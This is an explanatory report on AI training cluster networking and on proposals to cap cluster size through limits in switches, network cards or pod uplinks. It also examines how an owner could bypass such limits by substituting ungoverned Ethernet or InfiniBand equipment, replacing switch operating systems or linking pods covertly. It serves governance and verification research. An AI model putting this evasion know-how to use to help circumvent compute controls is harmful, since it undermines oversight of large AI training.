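# Can limits on AI cluster size enforced in network switches be bypassed with other networking equipment?

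## What does the network do in an AI training cluster?

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work on one model at the same time. Most of the arithmetic happens in accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. The largest clusters hold more than 100,000 of them. The switches, network cards, cables and software that connect the accelerators make up the cluster's fabric. Some proposals for governing AI would use a limit in the network equipment to cap how many accelerators can train together. Whether such a cap could be bypassed depends first on what data training has to move, and how fast.

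Developers need many accelerators because a single one is too slow and has too little memory. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, estimates that one accelerator would need more than three years to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text. A model with 100 billion parameters fills about 200 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, and training it takes roughly four to ten times as much. NVIDIA's H100, the chip used in many of the published results on large clusters, has 80 GB.

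### One training step

Training repeats a step with three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts the next token at each position. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how the prediction error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Finally, the weight update shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and the next step can start. A batch for a large language model is typically one to ten million tokens, too many to process at once, so each accelerator works through smaller mini-batches, adds up the gradients and updates the weights at the end.

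On a single accelerator, the training step itself needs no network. If eight accelerators each hold a full copy of the model and process an eighth of the batch, they compute different gradients because they process different text. The copies would diverge if each accelerator applied only its own gradients, so the accelerators first run an all-reduce, which sums values across all of them and returns the total to each one.

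The crude way to do this is for each accelerator to send all its gradients to every other accelerator. For large messages, the usual method is a ring. With *p* accelerators and *M* bytes of gradients, the software cuts the gradients into *p* chunks and passes them from neighbor to neighbor. The chunks circulate once to collect the sums and once more to distribute them. Each accelerator sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* × *M* bytes in total. Avesani and colleagues use a model about the size of GPT-2, with 128 million parameters and 256 MB of gradients. Eight accelerators in a ring would each send 448 MB, compared with 1.8 GB by the crude method.

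That formula matters for any limit on cluster size because the amount each accelerator sends levels off at 2*M* as *p* grows. A link fast enough for a hundred accelerators is therefore nearly fast enough for ten thousand. The number of rounds, however, grows as 2(*p* − 1), and each round has a fixed startup delay. For small messages, communication software therefore often arranges the accelerators in a tree, which needs only about 2 log₂ *p* rounds.

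A slow link delays all the accelerators because their work is synchronized. In a ring, each accelerator needs its neighbor's chunk before it can add its own and pass the sum along, so the ring runs only as fast as its slowest link. No copy can finish its weight update until the sums arrive. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model with 405 billion parameters on up to 16,384 H100s, reports that one slow machine could slow down thousands of others. The traffic also comes in bursts. Links run near full speed for some milliseconds, then go quiet while the accelerators compute. A link's peak speed can therefore limit training even when its average load is modest.

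Engineers often measure the combined loss with model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of an accelerator's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful training computation. Meta reached 43 percent on 8,192 accelerators and 41 percent on 16,384. About 40 percent is normal for a well-run cluster of that generation, and the network causes only part of the loss. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) also lists power limits, repeated computation and inefficient software among the causes.

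### Three ways to divide the work

The eight identical copies above are an example of data parallelism, which divides the training examples among copies of the model. In its plain form, it works only if the whole model fits on each accelerator. For larger models, developers also split the model across accelerators.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model into groups of layers. The first accelerator runs the first few layers and sends its output, called activations, to the accelerator with the next few. In the backward pass, gradients of the same size travel the other way. Traffic flows only between neighbors in the pipeline, but if data arrives late, the next accelerator sits idle. Even with instant links, some accelerators sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. Developers reduce this idle time by splitting the data into smaller pieces.

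Tensor parallelism splits the work within each layer. Several accelerators each compute part of the same matrix multiplication and must combine their partial results before the calculation can continue. The standard form takes four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

The table shows how much the three methods differ when each divides one training step on 524,288 tokens among eight accelerators. Its values come from multiplying out the tutorial's figures for its GPT-2-sized model.

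| Form of parallelism | What crosses the links | When | Data in one step | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | One all-reduce of 0.26 GB | Between servers, including distant ones |
| Pipeline | Activations and their gradients | Every mini-batch | 1.6 GB across each stage boundary | Between nearby servers |
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | Four times per layer in every mini-batch | All-reduces of 39 GB in total | Inside a server or rack |

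The proportions change with the model, since gradients grow with the number of parameters while activations grow with the width of the layers and the amount of text. Tensor parallelism remains the most demanding, largely because of its timing. In the tutorial's example, the forward pass requires a 50 MB all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds. To keep up, each accelerator in a ring would have to send about 470 gigabits per second (Gb/s), more than the 400 Gb/s network card of an H100 can deliver, even though the model is tiny by current standards.

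Large training runs combine the three kinds of parallelism and assign each to links that can handle its traffic. Meta divided 16,384 accelerators into 128 data-parallel copies of the model, each with 16 pipeline stages of eight accelerators that used tensor parallelism. Each group of eight stayed inside one server. Data parallelism used the longest paths because much of its communication can run in the background while the accelerators compute. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) describes the same division on more than 9,600 GPUs, where only the data-parallel and pipeline traffic depends on the layout of the switched network.

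Each of Meta's accelerators handled 1/128 of the model, or about 3.2 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, each would send roughly 13 GB in a ring all-reduce, which would take about a quarter of a second at 400 Gb/s. Meta summed gradients at four bytes per value, so the true traffic was somewhat higher. A whole step took about six seconds, based on Meta's reported computing speed and batch size. On links a hundred times slower, the same 13 GB exchange would take about 25 seconds, roughly four times as long as the original step.

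### Scale-up and scale-out networks

Because the demands differ so much, clusters have two main networks for training traffic. The scale-up network joins accelerators within a server or rack over very short, very fast links. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, is proprietary and connects GPUs directly or through special NVLink switches. The scale-out network joins servers and racks into a cluster. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson et al., 2026) observes that a single collective operation, such as one all-reduce, usually stays within one of the two networks.

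Published speeds are easy to misread because vendors quote NVLink in gigabytes per second with both directions added together, but network cards in gigabits per second one way. An H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink is 3,600 Gb/s in each direction, which is nine times the speed of its network card, according to APNIC's *GPU fabrics for GenAI workloads* (2023). The ratio was the same for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, going by the figures in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. For its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s of NVLink per GPU, and WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives a network card speed of 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s).

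| System | Accelerators joined by NVLink | NVLink per accelerator, each way | Network card per accelerator, each way | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 3,600 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s | 9 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 7,200 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s | 9 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 12,000 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s | 7.5 |

NVIDIA has lowered its bandwidth figure for Rubin's NVLink from 3.6 TB/s, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian news report from November 2026. Many pages still give the old figure.

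Speeds also vary within the scale-out network. Meta's cluster for Llama 3 had 16 GPUs to a rack and 192 racks to a pod, so each pod held 3,072 GPUs with full-speed links between them. Eight pods made up the cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, but the top layer of switches had only a seventh of the capacity needed for every GPU to communicate at full speed across pods. Meta's training run used 16,384 GPUs, too many for one pod, so one of the best-documented large runs already worked across a bottleneck of this kind. Meta's software kept traffic between pods to a minimum.

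In Google's TPU clusters, each chip connects directly to its neighbors in a grid whose edges wrap around, called a torus. The chips forward data for one another, so most traffic doesn't pass through a conventional switch. Patel and Nishball put the largest such group at 8,960 chips as of 2024.

Most clusters also have a front-end network, which loads training data, saves copies of the model and gives administrators access. It is slower and cheaper than the scale-out network, but it reaches the same servers. Patel and Nishball report that one major firm trained across several separate InfiniBand networks by sending the traffic between them over front-end Ethernet, and that Google did the same between groups of TPUs. Each group first sums its own gradients, then exchanges only that partial sum with the other groups, and finally distributes the combined result internally.

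### The parts of a fabric

Data sent from one server to another leaves through the network card. In ordinary networking, the operating system handles each transfer and may copy the data several times, which becomes a bottleneck at hundreds of gigabits per second. Training clusters avoid this with RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. With suitable network cards, RDMA can also access the accelerators' memory directly.

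RDMA commonly runs over two kinds of network, InfiniBand and Ethernet. InfiniBand was designed for supercomputers, uses its own specialized cards, links and switches, and has long been widely used for AI training. Ethernet is the general-purpose standard used in offices and data centers. RDMA over Ethernet is called RoCE, and its current version wraps the data in ordinary internet packets, so standard routing equipment can forward it. Ethernet accounted for about two-thirds of data-center switch sales for AI clusters in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher Dell'Oro in TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Face a Networking Bottleneck as GPU Clusters Grow* (2026).

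Some network cards, called SmartNICs or DPUs, have their own processors and can inspect, encrypt or limit a server's traffic. Cloud companies use them to keep their own control software separate from what customers run on the server. Lambda, a cloud provider, describes the DPU in the Vera Rubin rack this way.

Data leaves the card over copper cable or optical fiber. Copper cables are cheap and reliable but reach only about three meters at these speeds. Longer links use fiber, with a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. According to Patel and Nishball, the cheaper transceivers reach about 50 meters, while a type that can cost 2.5 times as much reaches 500 meters to two kilometers. Fast links over longer distances cost ten times as much or more.

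The other end of the cable connects to a switch. Its core is a switch chip, which receives packets on one port and sends them out on another. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chip handles 102.4 Tb/s, enough for 128 ports at 800 Gb/s. If a cluster has more accelerators than one switch has ports, it needs several layers of switches. Some switches also do part of the arithmetic. For example, NVIDIA's NVLink switches have circuits that sum data as it passes through, which takes some of the all-reduce off the GPUs.

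A small computer inside the switch runs the switch operating system, which turns ports on or off, loads the forwarding rules and sets any rate limits. InfiniBand also requires a central control program, called the subnet manager, which finds every device on the network, assigns addresses, works out the routes and loads them into the switches. A port cannot carry normal traffic until the subnet manager has activated it. The subnet manager can run on a switch or on an ordinary server. Ethernet does not require a central control program, although operators of large networks often add one. Ethernet switches can learn addresses from passing traffic or exchange routes among themselves.

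The word "unmanaged" has two meanings in this field. In the networking trade, an unmanaged switch is a simple device without configuration controls, which would make a poor backbone for a training cluster. In discussions of limits on cluster size, "unmanaged" means outside the governance limit, however sophisticated the equipment. An InfiniBand switch that its owner configures in every detail is still unmanaged in this second sense if it enforces no cap. Using "governed fabric" for networking that enforces a switch-level limit and "ungoverned fabric" for networking that does not avoids the ambiguity.

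A limit in a switch affects only the traffic that passes through that switch. Data can also move between the same accelerators over NVLink, over the front-end network, or through another card and cable to a switch without the limit. Whether these paths offer a practical way around the limit depends on whether an owner could train a large model over them, and how much slower training would be.

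## Where in the network could a limit on cluster size be enforced?

Proposals for limiting cluster size differ mainly in where they place the limit. Some build it into the accelerator. Others leave the accelerator unchanged and put the limit in the cluster's management software, its switches, its network cards, or a separate device on the link between a group of machines and everything else. Limits outside the accelerator could probably be in place years sooner, but they work only if the accelerators have no other fast connection.

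### The designs and where they came from

The idea grew partly out of US export controls. The October 2022 rules used a chip's interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, as one test of whether it needed an export license. A year later, the Commerce Department's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) revised the tests and, according to National Law Review, dropped interconnect bandwidth. The same document asked for public comment on safeguards built into chips, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank CNAS. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one proposal that came out of this request. It would keep communication between chips below 1 GB/s (8 Gb/s) outside a pre-authorized pod, a group of accelerators with fast links to one another. That limit is a fiftieth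 of the speed of an H100's network card.

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, a research organization, published a design of this kind called the fixed set. Each accelerator can communicate at high speed only with a preset group, and its links to anything else are slow. Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* reproduces RAND's summary. According to its subtitle, the paper aimed to exempt some chips from export controls. A foreign buyer could then have powerful accelerators as long as nobody could combine them into a large cluster.

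The argument for limiting connections instead of chips is that it leaves most uses alone. A cap on sales affects everyone who needs accelerators, while a cap on networking leaves each accelerator as fast as before and only prevents thousands of them from being used together on one model. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that smaller training runs could continue, as could inference (using a finished model to answer requests). Inference suits a pod because separate copies of a model can answer separate requests without exchanging gradients.

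O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible design, the adjustable cap. Each accelerator would have a secure cryptographic identity, which other accelerators would check before exchanging data with it. A regulator or another authorized body would cap the number of accelerators that could connect or their total bandwidth, and could raise the cap for a company with permission for a larger run. The accelerators would check the cap periodically and automatically cut back or shut down their links if it had been lowered.

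An adjustable cap also makes maintenance easier. Accelerators and network parts fail regularly in large clusters and have to be replaced. Under an adjustable cap, the replacement's identity only needs to be approved. A fixed set is meant to prevent such changes, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether the list of permitted chips can be updated securely. However, a cap that an authority can change remotely gives attackers a channel to attack.

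Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed enforcing the fixed set through data-center wiring instead of chip design. They were considering treaties, for instance between the United States and China, where each side needs evidence that the other isn't secretly training a large model. In their example, a pod of 128 accelerators keeps its fast internal links, but the connection out of the pod carries only enough data for inference. They expect this to need minor changes to existing technology and physical access for inspectors, but no access to the owner's code. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, later included the fixed set among the tools for a global pause on the largest training runs.

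### Inside the accelerator or outside it

If the limit were built into the accelerator, the owner could not bypass it by using different switches, because the chip itself would block fast traffic to anything outside its group. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues outline, a hardware root of trust (a protected part of the chip that verifies the rest) would check for altered firmware or extra connections. If it found either, the chip would stop working. Another option is to encrypt the traffic between accelerators and control who gets the keys.

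No existing accelerator limits cluster size. The H100, for example, does not restrict the data it exchanges with chips outside its NVLink group. CNAS estimates that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to make on-chip controls secure enough, and Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, the chips would therefore be in wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. CNAS suggests starting sooner with firmware updates that add an early form of operating license to exported chips, but these updates would not cap cluster size.

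Limits enforced outside the accelerator are attractive mainly because they can apply to chips already in use. The four possible enforcement points differ in the information available, the traffic that can be blocked and who controls them.

| Enforcement point | Information it has | What it can block | Who controls it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management software | Potentially the whole cluster | On InfiniBand, any port; elsewhere, whatever the devices allow | The owner | A few weeks' work if the owner cooperates |
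| Switch firmware | Its own ports and the devices attached to them | Traffic through that switch | The vendor writes it and the owner administers it | Rate limits exist; a lock against the owner needs development |
| Network card or DPU | One server's traffic through that card | That server's traffic through that card | The vendor writes it and the operator administers it | Prototype in 2026 |
| Limiter on the pod's uplink | Total traffic into and out of the pod | Traffic above the threshold on that link | Potentially an outside inspector, or both sides jointly | Standard parts, but no full trial |

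**Management software** has the most complete information about the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues give three examples from NVIDIA: NCCL carries out operations such as all-reduce, UFM manages InfiniBand networks, and DCGM monitors GPUs. InfiniBand seems especially convenient for a regulator because its subnet manager already has a map of the network and the means to enforce a cap, but the subnet manager runs on the owner's equipment, and Ethernet has no required equivalent. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a government could mandate management software without leaving cheap ways around it, and they question whether a mandate could cover every combination of layout and supplier.

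Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), supervised by Scher, built a small prototype of a traffic monitor for *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, using two servers with four A100 GPUs in total. A program on each server counted the data passing between the servers and sent the figures to a central database, which raised an alert when traffic crossed a threshold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that such a system would take a couple of person-weeks to engineer. They describe their version as trivially spoofable, because the owner's machines do both the measuring and the reporting. The program also monitored only the main Ethernet card and the links inside each server, while a complete one would have to cover every network card and the management network.

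**Switches** are a more direct place to enforce a limit. They already have the port controls and rate limits that a cap would need, and there are fewer switches than accelerators. With 128-port switches in two layers, 192 switches can connect 8,192 accelerators at full speed. But switches lack firmware that the owner can't change. Owners administer their own switches today, partly because they have to replace failed parts and route traffic around them. A governed switch would need to let owners do this without letting them change the limit, and I know of no convincing design that does both.

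**Network cards** with their own processors (DPUs) can already control traffic separately from the server that sends it. AMD describes a mode in which its Salina DPU sits in the path of the traffic, draws only power from the server and takes its instructions over the network, with no software on the server. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero-Trust Multi-DPU* (2026) describes a similar setup for BlueField-3 cards, with a service that reports on their health and traffic. In many AI servers, however, the DPU handles the front-end network while separate cards carry training traffic. NVIDIA has begun to change this in the Vera Rubin NVL72, where dedicated connections let the BlueField-4 DPU also manage the cards on the training network.

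These products protect a cloud company from its customers. A limit on cluster size would have to bind the cloud company itself, which buys the cards, installs them and holds the administrator credentials. The products' technical functions would still be useful for this, though their security assumptions would no longer hold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, another group working on verification, built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit bandwidth at the level of a server tray. This supports the claim that DPUs can enforce a limit when their operator wants them to.

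**A limiter on the pod's uplink** is the easiest option to take out of the owner's control. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes such a design for a pod of one 72-GPU rack. A traffic shaper, a device that holds a link to a set average rate, would sit on the rack's connection to the outside. It would measure only the amount of data, so an inspector would not need access to the model or to unencrypted user requests. Two rival governments that distrusted each other's hardware could each supply a shaper, with the two connected in series on the same link. A site with 16,384 accelerators would need 228 such uplinks, compared with 16,384 training-network cards, one for each accelerator.

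The uplink of a GB300 NVL72 rack consists of 72 training-network ports at 800 Gb/s each, or 57.6 Tb/s in total. Lucid Computing suggests a cap of 1 Gb/s for the whole rack. The practical way to impose such a cap is to disconnect the rack from the scale-out network and leave it one slow, guarded connection, so the traffic shaper can be cheap. A device that handles traffic inside the training fabric faces harder problems. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, which is about devices that copy traffic for inspection, Cankaya lists problems such as signal loss after an optical splitter and data spread over several fiber lanes.

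The limit then depends mostly on physical security. Lucid Computing calls for cameras, server enclosures, random inspections and an initial check inside each machine for undeclared network parts, including wireless ones. The design also has a router that sends each inference request to a random pod, so that pods can't easily pass work to one another. O'Gara and colleagues warn that, under any limit between pods, a small number of compromised devices could link clusters that are supposed to be separate, since only the summed gradients have to cross. An inspector who covers 99 percent of the uplinks could therefore still miss enough of them for the limit to be bypassed.

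### The visibility problem

Counting the accelerators in a cluster is hard because no single piece of equipment has information on all of them. O'Gara and colleagues note that a server's processor has information on its own internal connections and network ports, while network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly attached to them.

A switch can have the same number of neighbors in a small cluster as in a much larger one, so firmware that enforced a cap based only on those neighbors would treat the two clusters alike. For example, in a standard full-speed layout, a 128-port switch in the bottom layer uses 64 ports to connect to accelerators and 64 to connect to other switches. This is true whether the network has two layers of switches, which can connect 8,192 accelerators, or three, which can connect 524,288.

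Switches exchange routes, which can give a switch information about machines farther away. But one route may cover a whole block of addresses, and an address doesn't show whether an accelerator, a storage server or another network is behind it. The information is also secondhand, so a switch can rely on it only if all the neighbors that supply it are trustworthy.

Limiting how many other accelerators each one can communicate with doesn't cap the cluster's size either. In a ring all-reduce, each accelerator exchanges data with two neighbors, whether the ring has eight members or 8,000. To enforce a cap, someone has to count all the accelerators that data can reach through any chain of links. That requires a trusted map of the network, with a verified identity for each accelerator and some assurance that nothing is missing. The map also has to stay current as the owner replaces parts.

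Even with a perfect map of the network, a regulator would have to decide whether to cap physical connections or the number of accelerators in a single training run. A cloud company may have 20,000 accelerators on one fabric and rent them to hundreds of customers, none of whom trains anything large. A cap on physical connections would forbid that cluster. A cap on each training run would allow it, but the regulator would have to know which accelerators were working together and check again whenever a new job started.

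Fixed pods avoid much of this. A pod's limiter needs no information about the other pods, since the rule is the same whether the site has ten of them or a thousand. However, the inspector has to establish that the limiter covers every connection out of the pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would have the owner attest to this, and also that nobody has tampered with the measurements. Checking the exits of a single rack is much easier than mapping a data center, which is a strong reason to prefer fixed pods if the limit has to sit outside the accelerator. The inspector still has to check cables and hardware, though, because the limiter's own traffic figures can't show whether another connection bypasses it.

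### Costs for other users

Training clusters share their equipment with other kinds of computing, such as weather models and molecular simulations, that also need fast links between many machines. A switch that limits traffic by volume would slow these jobs along with AI training. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to avoid this, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test such workloads. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of a threshold that would stop the largest training runs while sparing legitimate supercomputing. Exempting scientific centers would help them but would also create a supply of fast networking outside the limit.

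The limit would also cause problems for AI companies that only serve finished models. Loading a model onto a pod takes far more data than answering requests, and in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, loading exceeded their limit. Lucid Computing sizes its pods for a model with 6 trillion parameters. Loading that model at 1 Gb/s would take more than 13 hours, assuming one byte per parameter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts above the limit, or loading models from a server that the inspector trusts.

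Lucid Computing would also turn each pod into what it calls a pure inference appliance. A model could still output a request to search the web or run code, but a system outside the pod would have to carry it out. The company expects only modest changes for ordinary text generation and much more disruption for fine-tuning, interactive debugging and research code. Since research and development take up a large share of AI companies' computing, such a rule would suit dedicated inference sites better than a company's whole fleet.

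### Readiness and law

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 hardware-level measures as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. It rates networking limits built into chips as speculative, the lowest rating, which applies to concepts without a clear route to implementation. It rates external limits on cluster size as near-term, meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research. The ratings are based on published literature and follow the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

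The later prototypes are consistent with the near-term rating. A setup with four GPUs and a monitor under the owner's control shows that the parts work together, but it is weak evidence of how well they would resist a determined owner. Lucid Computing says its own design has been neither implemented nor tested by attackers, although its engineers are working on a trial version. Al Ramiah and colleagues support the fixed set, but Ansari reports that they call its long-term usefulness increasingly questionable because training methods that need less communication are improving quickly.

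According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth to make it harder for a thief to copy a model's parameters out of the company's systems. Anthropic imposes these limits on itself and benefits from maintaining them, but an owner under a cap on cluster size might want to get around it.

No government appears to require a switch-level limit on cluster size. The closest US rule was part of Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set reporting requirements for cloud companies with clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 Gb/s of networking, but did not cap cluster size. The computing threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act bases its threshold on the total computation used to train a model, regardless of how the accelerators are connected. The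 Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms in exported AI chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists location checks and software authentication among the possible mechanisms, but no limit on how many chips an owner can connect.

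## Which networks could replace a governed one?

An owner could replace a governed network between servers with any of several others. Current accelerators work over InfiniBand, Ethernet from many suppliers and some cloud companies' own designs, and they don't check which of these is in use. The links inside a server or rack are much harder to replace, because the accelerator's ports fit only one kind of equipment. A cap on cluster size mostly concerns traffic between servers, which is the easiest part of the network to replace.

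### The substitution argument

A limit in a switch constrains an accelerator only if the accelerator has no other fast path to the rest of the cluster. If the owner can connect the same machines through equipment without the limit, a training run can use more accelerators than the limit allows.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early argument for capping cluster size, proposed restricting the chips' own communication, which would cover every path between them. A limit in network equipment covers only the paths through that equipment, so someone has to watch the others. Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal, inspectors would have to make random visits, watch the cabling with cameras, monitor the supply of interconnect equipment, and check that nobody had altered the approved slow cables to make them faster.

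A replacement network is useful to the owner only if it works with the accelerators, is available in large enough quantities, and is fast enough for training. The owner must also be able to run it undetected or be willing to accept the penalty. Product documentation and sales figures are enough to judge compatibility and supply, but judging speed and the risk of detection requires other evidence.

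The argument applies only to whoever controls the building. A customer who rents accelerators from a cloud company can't recable the data center, so a governed fabric's limit would apply to that customer even if ungoverned switches were on sale everywhere. A company that wants to obey the law would keep the governed fabric if the law required it. In that case, the law would be the main reason the company stayed within the limit, and the switch would mainly prevent accidental violations.

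### What the accelerator checks

An H100 connects to the scale-out network only through a network card, which it reaches over PCIe, the standard internal link for add-in parts. The card handles the cables and the protocol. Communication software such as NVIDIA's NCCL, or AMD's equivalent, RCCL, passes data to the card through a driver. The GPU needs no information about the switches, and its normal operation doesn't depend on who made them.

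Network cards and accelerators can depend very little on each other. For example, *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* (Shah, 2026) describes an 800 Gb/s Ethernet card from Broadcom, which competes with NVIDIA in networking, that works with any maker's accelerators. Plug-ins connect the card to the communication libraries NCCL and RCCL, so training programs run on it unchanged, and it reaches the accelerator's memory through a standard mechanism in the Linux kernel. In Broadcom's first tests, two servers with eight GPUs each ran an all-reduce at 384 GB/s, out of a maximum of 400 GB/s. This is good evidence that the card is compatible, but weak evidence of how it would perform in a cluster of thousands, because two servers are the easiest case.

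The Thor Ultra also has most of the features a regulator would want. It accepts only authenticated firmware, carries a protected identity, can limit traffic by port in hardware, and supports attestation, a cryptographic proof of which device and firmware are present. But attestation constrains an owner only if some other component won't work without it, and accelerators on sale today don't require it from the scale-out network. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which designs security modules for AI hardware, describes the network card as a promising place to retrofit such a module. The retrofit would have the same weakness as a governed switch if the owner could install a different card.

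Existing clusters show that buyers can choose the network separately from the accelerator. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer connects more than 10,000 of NVIDIA's GH200 chips with Slingshot, an Ethernet-based network from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Germany's JUPITER connects about 24,000 of the same chips with InfiniBand. Amazon rents out NVIDIA GPUs that it connects with its own network cards and protocol, the Elastic Fabric Adapter. Patel and Nishball found in 2024 that H100 buyers were divided among InfiniBand, NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet and switches based on Broadcom chips. One customer was then installing 100,000 H100s on Spectrum-X.

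### NVLink and its open rivals

NVLink is the one widely used fabric that an owner can't easily replace. NVIDIA designs the GPU ports, the switches and the firmware for both, and no independent company sells an NVLink switch. On servers with NVLink switches, NVIDIA's management software also has to set up the switches before programs can use the GPUs normally. Since 2025 NVIDIA has licensed NVLink to designers of other chips under the name NVLink Fusion, but it still controls who can take part.

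A regulator could therefore limit NVLink by dealing with a single company. But that would do little to cap the size of a training cluster, since NVLink already stops at the edge of a server or rack. An owner trying to get around a cap would keep NVLink for the traffic that needs it most and replace only the network between racks.

Other companies are trying to end NVIDIA's exclusive position inside the rack. AMD, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others back UALink, an open standard for scale-up networks. Its first full specification, published in April 2025, covers up to 1,024 accelerators, and any company that follows it can make compatible chips and switches. Another group of companies wants to use Ethernet for scale-up networks. The switch maker Arista released Ethernet designs for them in October 2026, with partners including AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Arista steps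 up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* (Cooney, 2026). The two efforts overlap in AMD's Helios rack, which carries UALink traffic over Broadcom's Ethernet switch chips.

Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) reports that Ethernet for scale-up networks entered volume production in the third quarter of 2026. Converge Digest's *AI back-end switch market set to exceed $100 billion by 2030* reports that Dell'Oro had forecast at the start of that year that Ethernet would come to dominate both scale-up and scale-out networks.

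An H100's NVLink ports can't carry Ethernet, so no new standard will open them to other switches. But an accelerator built with Ethernet scale-up ports could use switch chips from several suppliers for its fastest links too. As more accelerators were built this way, a limit that relied on NVIDIA's control of NVLink would cover a smaller share of new ones. Rules that treat scale-up and scale-out switches differently would also become harder to write, because both kinds of switch could contain the same chip.

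### InfiniBand

InfiniBand is an open standard, but NVIDIA has made nearly all InfiniBand cards and switches for AI clusters since it bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020. NVIDIA also writes the firmware for this equipment. The cluster's owner runs the subnet manager, which has an open-source version. As with NVLink, a regulator could reach most of the equipment through NVIDIA.

Owners could switch from a governed InfiniBand network to Ethernet. Many of NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 cards, the usual network cards in H100 servers, support both, so an owner could switch without replacing every card. The owner would lose SHARP, a feature of InfiniBand switches that adds up gradients as they pass through. Patel and Nishball estimate that SHARP theoretically doubles network bandwidth, since each GPU sends about half as much data. Measurements would be needed to tell whether training is noticeably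 slower without it.

SHARP also complicates proposals to encrypt traffic, because a switch must be able to read the numbers it adds up. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that any switch performing such calculations would have to be a governed device too.

### Ethernet

Ethernet is the hardest fabric to govern because different companies control different layers of it. Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco design switch chips, as does NVIDIA for its own products. Another company may build the switch around the chip. Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer, builds switches for large cloud companies, while Arista, Cisco and HPE sell switches under their own names. The operating system may come from another source.

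A cap would be easiest to write into the switch's operating system, which is also the layer that owners replace most often. *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* (Morgan, 2026) describes how the largest cloud companies separate the operating system from the switch and run their own. Others use SONiC, an open-source system that Microsoft created and transferred to the Linux Foundation in 2022. SONiC communicates with the switch chip through a standard interface, so largely the same software runs on chips from Broadcom, Marvell and NVIDIA. A cap in a vendor's operating system would bind these owners only if the switch could not start any other operating system. That restriction would end an arrangement that the largest buyers chose partly to avoid depending on one vendor.

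The switch chip is probably the best place for a limit that has to sit in Ethernet switches, because a cap there would be harder to remove and only a few companies design chips fast enough for AI clusters. However, the same chips are used in web hosting, storage and telephone networks, and they have no reliable way to tell an accelerator from any other device. Vendors would have to sell a governed version for AI and an ungoverned version for everything else, and the ungoverned version would be the obvious replacement for the governed one.

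Standards make it easier to mix equipment from different suppliers. RoCE already lets cards from one company work with switches from another. In June 2025 the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, released the first full specification for an Ethernet system designed for AI and scientific computing, covering cards, switches, optics and cables. TechRepublic cautions that such open standards don't make every product interchangeable. Patel and Nishball report that NCCL worked well on NVIDIA's own networks from the start, but buyers of Broadcom-based switches had to adapt and tune it themselves. They expected any firm that could afford a $4 billion cluster to have enough engineers for that. Buyers of Broadcom-based switches could also use standard transceivers and copper cables from any vendor, while Spectrum-X customers largely had to buy NVIDIA's.

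### Huawei and suppliers outside the United States

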